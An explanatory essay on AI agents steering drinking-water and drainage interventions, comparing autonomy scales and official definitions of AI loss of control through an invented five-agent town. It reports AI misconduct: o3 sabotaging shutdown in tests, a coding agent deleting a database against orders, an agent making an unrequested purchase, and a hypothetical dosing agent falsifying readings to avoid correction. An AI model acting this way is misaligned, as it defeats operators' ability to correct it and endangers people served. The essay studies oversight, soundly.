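# When AI systems act together in infrastructure and public health: is it a loss of human control, and where is the line?

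## What does it mean for AI systems to steer an intervention?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and can act through tools, such as a web browser, a database or a pump controller, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. Two or more agents that share information or divide work towards a joint result form a collaboration of AI systems. Researchers are now testing such groups on services that people depend on, such as drainage and drinking water. In these services, an agent's output can become an intervention, which is an action that changes something outside the computer, such as a valve setting, a power flow, a prescription or an order to the public. Whether people have lost control or have delegated work they still govern depends on which part of the work the AI systems do and what a person can still do about it.

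### The control loop

Automatic control of a physical process runs in a loop. Sensors measure the state of the process, a person or a device compares the measurement with a goal and chooses a response, and a pump, valve or switch carries it out. The sensors then measure the result, and the loop repeats. A household thermostat works this way with one measurement and one switch. The US standards agency NIST uses the term operational technology for programmable systems that monitor or directly change the physical world, from factory controls to transport systems (*Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, 2023). In public health, the loop is slower and mostly runs through people. Laboratories report cases, officials assess them, and a warning or a vaccination drive follows.

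An AI system steers an intervention to the extent that its output determines what happens, when and how strongly. It may collect readings, turn them into a forecast, choose the response or send the command, but sending the command is neither necessary nor sufficient for steering. If an operator sees a single recommendation and has no time to question it, the AI system may be steering even though the operator presses the button. A device that opens a valve with no person present steers very little if engineers fixed all its responses in advance.

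### Fixed rules, learned controllers and agents

In *From Rule-based to Agentic*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) compare three ways of running the same pumps. They simulated a sewer network in eastern China that carries both sewage and rainwater, with seven pumps in two stations. The real stations currently follow a fixed rule, which starts a pump when the water in its storage tank reaches a set level and stops it when the water falls to a lower one. This is fixed automation. It doesn't need a person to run it from hour to hour, and anyone can tell from the rule what it will do.

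The second method, model predictive control, simulates the next half hour, searches for the pump schedule with the least flooding and overflow, carries out the first ten minutes of that schedule and then starts over. People set the goal and the model of the sewer, and the computer works out a new schedule each time. The third method used two AI agents built on language models. One fetched official rainfall warnings from the web and turned them into a structured forecast. The other issued pump commands based on that forecast, measurements from 13 points in the network and written operating experience, without a hard-coded control algorithm.

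The agents cut flooding and overflow by 69.1 to 90.6 per cent compared with the rule over ten real rainfall events, largely because they started the pumps before the rain arrived. The rule was easy to beat because it does not account for the weather. Model predictive control did better, at 78.9 to 95.3 per cent, but only because the researchers assumed complete knowledge of the water everywhere in the network and let each calculation run as long as it needed. Each calculation took more than 1,000 seconds, longer than the ten-minute interval it was meant for.

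Unlike all of these, a learned controller gets its behaviour from training, usually over many simulated runs, and then maps each state of the system directly to an action. In *WaterAdmin*, Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026) placed one beneath a layer of language-model agents in a simulated drinking-water network. The agents read descriptions of local events and sent the controller a demand forecast, and the controller set pump speeds and valve positions. The researchers deliberately did not let the agents control the pumps, arguing that language models may produce physically impossible commands, settle on poor solutions and respond too slowly. Tian and colleagues let their agents command the pumps and measured response times under 50 milliseconds, so designers disagree about where in the control loop an agent belongs.

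The *WaterAdmin* results also show how much depends on the goal people set. With six-hour forecasts, the combined system used 0.85 megawatt-hours of energy per hour, compared with 2.96 for the learned controller alone and 30.01 for the simulator's built-in rule. But pressure fell below the permitted minimum in 14.95 per cent of cases under the combined system, compared with 3.09 per cent under the rule, which kept pressure too high nearly all the time. A utility worried about dry taps may judge these results differently from one worried about its electricity bill.

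The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, contrast OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, under which language models direct their own processes and use of tools. An older tradition in computer science also counts "reactive" agents, which follow condition-action rules, so the pump rule would qualify. For control, the useful difference is how well people can foresee a system's behaviour. When Tian and colleagues replaced phrases in their agents' instructions with synonyms, the control performance changed. Even for the steadiest of four language models, the coefficient of variation (typical spread relative to the average) was 4.8 per cent. A water-level trigger has no such sensitivity to wording. The researchers therefore added a final check on each command's timing and its agreement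 with the operating rules, and the system used the old pump rule whenever a command failed.

### From advice to unsupervised action

The same AI system can have very different powers depending on the role its designers give a person. In advisory use, the AI recommends, and a person decides and acts. In approval mode, the AI prepares an action that happens only if a person says yes. In veto mode, the AI acts unless a person says no in time. In unsupervised action, the AI acts and no one is assigned to stop the action before it takes effect.

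Approval and veto use the same on-screen alert and the same two buttons, but they differ when the operator doesn't respond. If the operator has fallen asleep, a system that needs approval takes no action, while a system subject to veto goes ahead with every action it proposes.

Many documents use coarser terms. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) distinguishes between a "human in the loop" for every action, a "human on the loop" who can intervene while the agent acts, and full autonomy without real-time oversight. "On the loop" is broader than veto mode because it also covers a person who can step in only after the action has begun.

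A system's place on these steps depends on how its output is used as well as on the software. *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* (2026) describes a treatment plant where a language model interprets the state of the process every 15 minutes, recommends aeration settings every 30 minutes and advises on chemical dosing every hour. Conventional controllers still determine the final settings. The use is advisory if an operator reads the advice and enters a new target. If the advice goes straight to the controller, the controller's limits still apply, but nobody has decided on the change.

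### Two scales

Engineers have ranked these arrangements since 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, running from full human control to full computer control. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, rated automation separately for acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action, each on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic. They proposed that designers choose the levels first by their effect on the people who work with the system, and then by the system's reliability and the severity of its consequences.

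Sorted by these four functions, the water systems above come apart:

| System | Gathering information | Analysing it | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pump rule | Level sensor | Comparison with a set level | Rule written in advance | Automatic |
| Tian and colleagues | Sensors and an AI agent | AI agents | AI agent, with the rule as fallback | Automatic |
| Wen and colleagues | Sensors and AI agents | AI agents forecast demand | Learned controller | Automatic |
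| Wastewater plant with an operator who takes the advice | Sensors | Language model | Operator | Conventional controller |

A single number for how automated a system is would hide which parts of the work are automated. The pump rule acts fully automatically but does almost no analysis. At the wastewater plant, a language model analyzes the data around the clock, but a person chooses the target.

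Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. They name five levels after the role left to the user. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares planning and execution with the agent and can take over its part. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can read the logs, but can intervene only by shutting everything off with an emergency switch. Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with one research task, using the same model and tools, to argue that autonomy is a design choice and does not simply follow from capability. They also distinguish autonomy from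 the power to act, since an agent whose only tool is a calculator may run unattended for months and change very little.

Two features of this scale matter a lot for infrastructure. First, veto mode has no natural place on it, because an approver has to say yes and an observer can only stop all actions, not refuse a single one. Second, a "user" may be another AI. If a forecasting agent asks a dosing agent for a change and a checking agent approves it, the dosing agent has an approver, but there may be no person involved.

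*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rated 30 widely used general-purpose agents and found that most operate across a range of levels. The split was sharpest on business platforms, where people configure an agent at levels 1 or 2, and a new email or changed database entry can then set it running at levels 3 to 5 with nobody involved. Twenty of the 30 products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, but four that run on their own had none.

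Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to ranking systems on a single scale from human to computer control, because it suggests that more automation always means less human control. He proposes separate axes for automation and human control. A surgical robot is highly automated and gives the surgeon finer control than a bare hand. Airbags and pacemakers are highly automated but allow little control in the moment, because there is no time for it, and trust in them comes from testing and monitoring. His example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, where flight software relied on a single sensor and the pilots had no training in switching to manual override. If he is right, it will be hard to use a system's level of autonomy to draw the line between delegation and lost control.

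### How agents divide the work

When there are several agents, it also matters who instructs whom. The most common textbook form is a coordinator with workers. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes a single coordinator that gathers information from the other agents, keeps the authority to decide and gives instructions. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026) lists easier auditing and policy enforcement among the advantages, but warns that the coordinator can become a bottleneck when a complex problem generates too many messages for it to handle.

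In a second form, one part of the system proposes an action and another checks it. In *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026), a language model proposes how much water to drain from a treatment tank and for how long, and the system evaluates what each proposal would lead to. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) calls this pattern evaluator-optimizer and lists it with sequential and parallel work as the three patterns that cover most of what teams run in production.

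Agents can also work as peers that exchange messages directly. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, call this decentralised, as distinct from independent agents, whose separate results are only pooled at the end, and hybrids, which add peer-to-peer links to a coordinator. A coordinator gives a person an obvious place to intervene, but a group of peers has no such place unless somebody builds one. Groups can also fail differently from a single agent, because one agent may rely on another's mistake as evidence.

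### A town with five agents

In an invented town of 100,000 people, the water utility runs five AI agents. The sensor agent reads the instruments in the treatment works and the pipes. The forecast agent estimates the risk of contamination, the dosing agent sets the chlorine dose, and the notice agent drafts notices telling residents to boil their water. The checking agent reviews the work of the other four, which can dispute its findings. The utility and the health department have given the agents a mandate, which defines their goals, limits and powers. It caps the dose at 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre and lists the conditions for a boil-water notice. The utility also has a fallback, a safe way to run the service when the AI systems are switched off. The night operator can manually turn on a system that adds chlorine in a fixed proportion to the flow. NIST recommends this kind of fallback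 for operational technology in general, moving in stages from full automation to more human involvement and then to manual operation.

At 2:10 one night, after heavy rain, the treated water turns cloudy and chlorine levels drop in the eastern district's pipes. The forecast agent estimates a 30 per cent chance that harmful bacteria will reach the taps there by six o'clock. The dosing agent calculates an increase in the chlorine dose from 1.0 to 1.6 milligrams per litre. The notice agent drafts a warning for 30,000 residents, and the checking agent finds no contradiction between the readings, the forecast, the dose and the warning.

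In advisory use, the operator reads all this on a screen, turns up the dosing pump herself and calls the health officer on duty, who decides whether to issue a warning. In approval mode, the new dose and the finished notice wait for two confirmations, one from the operator and one from the health officer. If the officer's phone is off, 30,000 people don't get the notice. In veto mode, the AI systems raise the dose at 2:25 and send the notice at 3:10 unless somebody objects, so if the officer's phone is off, the notice goes out without any official having read it. With unsupervised action, the systems change the dose at 2:11 and send the notice a minute later, and the operator learns of both from the log.

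The town could choose a different step for each intervention. It could put the dose in veto mode, because a rise within the mandate is modest and the operator can turn it down again, and keep the notice in approval mode, because a warning can't be taken back once 30,000 people have read it. On the scale of Parasuraman and colleagues, the two interventions would then have the same high automation in gathering and analysing information and differ only in how automated the decision is. Gathering and analysis are equally automated at every step, including advisory use, so even an operator who turns up the pump by hand knows about the eastern district only what the sensor and forecast agents have put on her screen.

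## What do the current definitions count as loss of control?

Whether the town's water agents are out of human control when they act unsupervised at 2:11 depends on the definition, and governments and researchers have not agreed on one. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, which studies risks from advanced AI, looked for a definition that policymakers could apply, but found none in the AI literature or in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. In aviation, the term can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and in the nuclear industry it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) urge governments to establish a shared definition and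 note that there is no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

### The wording

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as scenarios in which "one or more general-purpose AI systems" (AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks) "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Stix and colleagues noted that the 2025 edition's phrase, "no clear path to regaining control", left it unclear whether a situation with a very costly but possible recovery would count. The 2026 wording includes such situations.

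The EU's definition is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The definition covers the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Because of the word "reliably", the definition could apply even to a model that usually obeys.

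Somani and colleagues define loss of control as "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the US-based Institute for Security and Technology, describes a hypothetical state in which an AI system "diverges from authorized constraints" so far that the operator is "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert undesired and unintended outcomes".

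The broadest definition is in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It counts any one of seven behaviours by an AI system as loss of control. The first six are acting against its instructions or programming, deviating from its operators' rules, altering rules or safety constraints without authorisation, exceeding its intended scope, pursuing unintended goals, and subverting oversight or shutdown. The seventh covers a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

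### Recovery, harm, rules and numbers

The definitions differ most on recovery. For Bengio and colleagues, people have lost control only if getting it back would be extremely costly or impossible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues require that people can't correct the outcome, which can outlast the AI system's misbehaviour. After a mistaken boil-water notice, the operator can regain control of the notice agent in seconds by switching it off, but she can only partly correct the outcome because a correction won't reach everyone. The RAND, EU and Senate definitions set no condition on recovery, so a ten-minute lapse could qualify.

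Only Somani and colleagues make harm a general condition, and they accept potential catastrophe as meeting it. The U.S. Senate bill's definition mentions harm only in the last of its alternatives. Bengio and colleagues set no minimum level of harm, though they limit their discussion to particularly severe scenarios. The Code's definition doesn't mention harm, but the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, a category the AI Act limits to risks that have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread "at scale across the value chain".

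The bill treats a threat to critical infrastructure as a separate type of incident from loss of control, and the European Commission's Code has a separate duty to report serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. An AI system could therefore contribute to a water crisis without anyone losing control of it, and a loss of control need not cause any damage.

The definitions differ on whether the AI must break a rule. For Tkeshelashvili and colleagues it must, because it has to leave its authorised constraints. Six of the seven alternatives in the Senate bill also involve a departure from what people ordered, permitted or intended. Somani and colleagues place the failure in human oversight, so an AI system that obeys a badly written limit could meet their definition. The Code's full text, reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett,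 Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), lists deception and resistance to changes of goal as possible sources of the risk but requires neither. Bengio and colleagues don't mention rules. They write only about active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, and set aside the passive kind, in which people come to rely on AI and stop checking.

Bengio and colleagues' definition is also the only one of the five that refers to "one or more" systems. The others refer to a model, an AI or an AI system, and the Senate bill defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool". To apply a singular definition to a group of agents, somebody has to find the agent that went wrong. That's easy if the dosing agent exceeds its cap, but much harder if all five agents follow their own instructions and together produce a result that nobody wanted.

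### Degrees of lost control

Stix and colleagues propose treating loss of control as a matter of degree. They place an event on two axes, severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Persistence covers both the AI system's further actions and the harmful process it has already started. In the town, the operator might switch off the dosing agent at once and still need hours to flush over-chlorinated water out of the pipes.

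For Stix and colleagues, a deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain, so they don't count it as loss of control. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible; human extinction would be an example.

A review of 130 works, carried out to find out what researchers mean by "loss of control", found 40 scenarios that at least one of four official definitions would cover. Only 12 had enough detail for an estimate of the economic cost. Four of these ended in human extinction, two in disruption of critical infrastructure and two in engineered pandemics. The other four described a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

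The researchers then used the cost in dollars as a stand-in for both axes, arguing that events cost more when they hurt more people and when they last longer. They converted each cost to a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Scores run from 0, for a cost of $1, to 100, for a cost of $550 trillion. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is at $1.4 billion, or a score of 62. The least costly scenario, at $30 billion, scores 71, so none counted as a deviation. Eight scenarios counted as bounded loss of control and four as strict.

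Stix and colleagues concede that cost may not be the perfect measure and that their boundaries aren't exact. They could not calculate persistence separately, so they gave each scenario the same score for persistence as for severity. Their graph therefore cannot show how to treat an event that is severe but brief, or mild but hard to stop. They also acknowledge that extinction may be overrepresented because its cost is easy to calculate.

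Another weakness of their conclusion that small incidents fall outside loss of control is that it relies on the scenarios researchers chose to describe in detail. People who write about the dangers of future AI have little reason to work out how much harm a wrong chlorine dose would do.

The $1.4 billion threshold is also a poor fit for water utilities. Stix and colleagues adjusted it for inflation from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. The same assessment set the threshold at $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. An AI failure that contaminated a city's water at a cost of $500 million would be only a deviation on the Stix scale, although the assessment would have counted a cyberattack that did the same damage as a national-level event.

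Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also have a scale, but it mostly measures how far seven warning signs have spread: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and a gradual drift away from safe behaviour. It has five warning levels above a baseline of zero.

| Level | What observers find |
|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | No warning signs in research, testing or real use |
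| 1 (low) | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 (medium) | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same sign |
| 3 (high) | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern across different uses |
| 4 (severe) | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 (emergency) | Control mechanisms compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

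The report takes no position on the current level, but it states that the signs have appeared in real deployments as well as in experiments, which rules out level 1 by its own criteria. The upper levels are harder to apply because the report does not make clear whether measurable harm alone is enough for level 4. If it is, a single faulty dose that makes one resident sick could fall in the same class as a wave of incidents across many companies.

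### Control as staying within safety limits

The definitions so far concern control of the AI. Safety engineers often start from control of the process, in this case the town's water. Barrett and colleagues use a method called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats an organisation and its machines as one control system. The controller has to keep the process within set limits, called safety constraints. For drinking water, one constraint might be a minimum and maximum chlorine level at every tap. If the process moves outside its constraints, control has been lost, whatever the cause.

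Barrett and colleagues stress that an AI can help create a hazard while working exactly as its developers trained it, so on this view nothing needs to have broken and no AI needs to have disobeyed. The method sorts unsafe commands into four types, and the town's dosing agent could produce all of them. It could fail to raise the dose when bacteria threaten, raise it when the water is clean, raise it three hours late, or leave it high for a week. Barrett and colleagues worry most about errors of timing and duration, because an AI system may act much faster than the people who supervise it.

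STAMP also describes a stage before control is lost. Controls can degrade while everything still seems fine, for example because a long run without accidents has made managers complacent, or because an operator's understanding of the plant is out of date. Regular audits and reviews of every change can reveal this before an event such as a storm exposes it.

The weak point in Barrett and colleagues' definition is that somebody has to set the right constraints. They include missing and inadequate constraints among the causes of lost control, but a utility can't detect that it has crossed a limit it never set. They also examine only the simple case of people supervising a process that contains an AI, and leave interactions between several agents to future work.

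### The town's agents under each definition

Suppose the town's agents run on general-purpose language models and act unsupervised. In one version of the night, they stay within their mandate. The dosing agent raises the dose to 1.6 milligrams per litre, the notice goes out because the readings meet the agreed conditions, and the tap water stays safe. In the other version, the dosing agent sets the dose at 2.6 milligrams, above the cap of 2, and the checking agent accepts it. The operator notices at 2:40, switches the agents off and starts the manual fallback. By 2:50 the dose is back to normal, and nobody falls ill.

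| Definition | Within the mandate | Above the cap | What decides the verdict above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | No | No | The operator regained control quickly and cheaply |
| European Commission | No | Yes if read literally; probably no as a systemic risk | Whether a failure in one town can be systemic |
| Somani and colleagues | No | Probably no | Whether the overdose could have been catastrophic |
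| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | No | No, but possibly a level 2 warning | The operator could still correct the dose |
| U.S. Senate | No | Yes | The agent broke its operators' rule |
| Stix and colleagues | No | No, a deviation | The harm was small and easy to contain |
| Barrett and colleagues | No | Yes, until the dose is safe again | Whether the cap is a safety constraint |

None of the definitions counts unsupervised action alone as a loss of control. Even the Senate bill's list does not cover five agents that change the water supply of 100,000 people while the operator is not watching, if the agents follow human instructions and the change turns out well.

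The definitions agree only when the agent's mandate is sound. If a typing error had set the cap at 20 milligrams and the dosing agent had raised the dose to 15, it would have obeyed its rule and made the water unsafe. STAMP would count that as a loss of control. Somani and colleagues' definition may count it too, because the town's oversight failed to constrain the agent adequately. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' definition would not, because the agent stayed within its authorised constraints.

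Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control is hard to meet in a single waterworks. Even if the dosing agent had locked the operator out of her screen, the definition would not apply as long as a technician could cut the power to the pump and the town could run on the fallback.

### Too broad and too late

The U.S. Senate bill counts it as loss of control when an AI system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". The notice agent would meet this definition if the operator asked for a 100-word warning and it wrote 120 words. The first six alternatives in the bill's definition set no minimum for harm, duration or difficulty of recovery, so almost any agent will eventually meet one of them.

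Stix and colleagues give two examples of real faults that a broad reading of the Code would also count as loss of control. A coding system wiped a company's production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator bought a product when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues class both as deviations and warn that calling such cases loss of control could lead to "crying wolf". They argue that the Code can't have been meant to include them, since neither fault had a significant effect on the EU market. That is a reasonable legal reading, but someone who saw only the Code's one-sentence definition would not reach it.

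The same behaviour can count as loss of control under one definition but not another. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe tests that Palisade Research, an AI safety group, ran in a sealed-off computer environment. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 early trials. Under the Senate bill, each act of sabotage is a loss-of-control scenario because the model subverted shutdown. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues classify such a laboratory result on its own as a level 1 warning. Bengio and colleagues would not count it as loss of control, because the researchers could end the experiment.

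A narrow definition avoids false alarms, but it can't be used to warn people in time, because they can rarely be sure that regaining control is impossible until they have tried and failed. When the town's operator reaches for the switch at 2:40, she doesn't yet know whether the definition of Bengio and colleagues applies. It applies only if the switch, the power cut and everything else fail, and by then it is too late for a warning. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" for the related reason that it may be hard to pinpoint when people lost control, especially in advance. Strict loss of control is the extreme case, since human extinction would leave nobody to apply the definition.

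How much either fault matters depends on what the definition is used for. The Senate bill would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy to gather data on how likely AI systems are to cause loss-of-control incidents. Recording small malfunctions makes sense there, since some may be early signs of larger ones, but the same wording would be a poor trigger for emergency powers.

Bengio and colleagues, like Stix and colleagues, look for danger before their definitions apply. They examine the conditions under which people use an AI system: how critical the service is, what the system can access and what it has permission to do. A utility can check all of these before the first storm and act on what it finds, for instance by installing a dosing pump that physically cannot deliver more than 2 milligrams per litre.

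## Can people lose control by handing it over on purpose?

In the town with five water agents, the utility and the health department wrote the mandate and decided which actions would wait for a person. Nobody took control of the chlorine dose by force or trickery. People disagree about whether the town still governs its water. Some hold that delegating a task is a way of using control, and others that people can willingly give control away and then no longer have it.

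The case for delegation starts from ordinary government. A city that hires a contractor to run its waterworks sets the standard the water has to meet and can end the contract if the water falls short, but it does not decide when each pump starts. A mayor who tried to control every valve would have little time left to decide what the city needs. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery company whose drivers decide how to drive and unload. The parcels still arrive on time, which is what the company wanted control for. If the company is in control of its deliveries, it is hard to see why a utility should lose control merely because its workers are AI agents.

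The opposing argument is that people can lose control even when they freely agree to hand it over. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, explain that a drunk driver, a common example in philosophy, can be responsible for a crash because he chose to drink, even if he was too impaired to be responsible at the wheel. The example also shows that a free choice can leave a person without control, since the driver chose to drink and then couldn't steer. A city that can no longer check its contractor's work, correct it or take the job back would be in a similar position, even if it signed the contract freely.

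The two sides disagree more about facts than about principle. Hardly anyone would claim that a city controls the work it contracts out if it can't end the contract. The dispute is over whether people can still check the work, correct it and take it back once AI agents are doing it.

### Passive and active loss of control

Deliberately handing over control can lead to passive loss of control, in which people stop checking. Unlike active loss of control, it does not require the AI systems to resist. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, take this distinction from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. In their account of the passive kind, organisations delegate because of competition or because they trust the AI's decisions. The decisions then become too complex or opaque for people to oversee effectively.

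In the town, a passive loss might begin when a health officer has found every boil-water notice justified for two years and starts confirming them without reading them. She can still refuse one, but she no longer knows when she should. In an active loss, the dosing agent might learn that operators turn the dose down after high readings, and start reporting lower ones. A passive loss can make an active one worse, because a utility that has stopped checking its agents will take longer to notice that one is hiding information.

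Researchers have some evidence on active loss of control. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a label that describes the strength of the evidence rather than the probability. None of the studies scored high on whether its results would carry over to real use, and the newest systems studied dated from mid-2025. The review did not cover passive loss of control, so it does not estimate how often organisations lose control by choosing to hand it over.

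Uuk and colleagues also draw on the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who distinguishes four kinds of control by how an AI system treats instructions. Under explicit control, it follows orders to the letter. Under implicit control, it applies common sense to them, and under intention-based control, it works from a model of what people want. Under delegated control, it does what it predicts people would approve of, without waiting for a command. Literal obedience is unsafe, because an agent ordered to kill all bacteria in the pipes might poison the residents. But full delegation means the system no longer follows human commands or intentions, which is a loss of control even if everybody agreed to it. The workable arrangements lie between these extremes, but any discretion that makes a system more sensible also makes it harder to predict.

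### How sensible delegations can add up

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control through many small delegations, without a takeover or a sudden jump in what AI can do. In its account, economies and governments serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people's work. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it disappear. In the US, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of economic output for over a century. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to listen to them, and it would have much less reason if its revenue came mainly from taxes on AI profits.

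Competition pushes companies to hand decisions to AI systems. A company that insists on strict human oversight may be slower and costlier than rivals that don't, so its managers have good reason to delegate too. As people contribute less work, they have less income to spend and less leverage when they strike. Companies that gain from the shift can use their money to influence laws and public opinion in its favour, which makes it harder to reverse.

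Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off while their share of influence shrinks. In the more extreme outcome, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford basics such as land and energy even though the economy looks rich. Either can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone, which is why they argue that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough.

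The argument also applies on a smaller scale, to water supply. Suppose twenty towns each replace their night operators with AI agents to keep bills down, and each council can defend its own decision. Young people see few jobs ahead and stop training as operators, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. After ten years the region can't run its waterworks by hand, though no council voted for that. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which lesser disruptions wear down a society's resilience until one critical event triggers a catastrophe. Nobody could trace such a catastrophe to a single agent.

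This argument about the future depends on assumptions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The pressure to delegate also varies between services. A water utility is usually a local monopoly, so it can employ a second operator without losing customers to a cheaper rival, although a tight budget can still push it to delegate. And while humanity as a whole might never recover from being disempowered, a region that notices its shortage of operators can train more. Even so, the argument exposes a gap in how organisations approve delegation. A council that judges each step separately never finds out whether people could still run the service if they had to take back all the steps at once.

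### Control as setting and reaching goals

Chin and colleagues criticize writers on loss of control for rarely explaining what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens without any action, and a lottery winner did not control the draw, because luck isn't reliable. Their definition concerns whether people get the results they care about, while most official definitions concern whether people can restrain the AI. A town could therefore lose control of its water without any AI system gaining control of it, for instance if a faulty agent jams the pumps.

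The definition has four conditions, including that people must be able to set goals and change them later. An expensive AI system built for one purpose can make changing goals harder, because its owners may hesitate to abandon it when their priorities change.

People also need a working control loop, and a fault in any part can break it. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the false readings led to a complete loss of control of the aircraft.

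The third condition is enough capacity to respond to whatever happens, which the cybernetics researcher Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard fails this condition, and so does a powerful heater whose thermostat takes one reading a year. Chin and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it will do. A heater's extra power is no help in a blizzard if its owner never lets it run at full power. Similarly, the town's cap on chlorine prevents an overdose, but it would also prevent the right dose on a night when the water needed more than the cap allows.

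Finally, for people to keep control, everyone and everything working for them must have goals that fit theirs well enough. When a driver steals his employer's truck, the company loses control of the delivery even though the driver still controls the truck. Colleagues can also work against each other, as when one manager hires staff to raise output and another dismisses them to save money.

Control in this sense always belongs to somebody and concerns a particular goal. Chin and colleagues write it as a function f(g, s), where g is a goal and s is a system for reaching it. The result is "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably reach it. People are in control of g if they have at least one system s for which

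f(g, s) = yes

People can lose control over one goal and keep it over another, even if one is a step towards the other. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four ruptured compartments, so its crew could have lost control of those four and probably still reached New York. The ship sank because the iceberg ruptured five.

Whether people in the town have lost control depends on which people and which goal we mean. At 2:11, the operator does not control the timing of the dose, but the utility may still control the safety of the water. Residents of the eastern district may control neither if they have no say over the mandate and no other source of water.

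The definition is so broad that Chin and colleagues count missing a train as a loss of control, and they let whoever sets a goal decide what "reliably" means. The definition alone can't distinguish a crisis from a nuisance, so they emphasize whether people can recover. The definition is more useful for identifying how deliberate delegation can fail. For example, a town whose agents deliver clean water every day may seem to be in control until residents want something different, such as less chlorine, and find that nobody can change the goal.

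### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments wanted more than a person who is merely present. Someone can be "in the loop" and only push a button when a light goes on. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* mentions the further problem that people may have to supervise systems whose speed and scale far exceed their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

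To meet the tracking condition, a system has to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and facts, even when circumstances change. They describe an image classifier that separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The town's dosing agent could make the same kind of error. If every contamination in its training data followed heavy rain, it might learn to respond to rain instead of bacteria, and nobody would notice until bacteria got into the water on a dry day.

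Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly blame that person for those effects.

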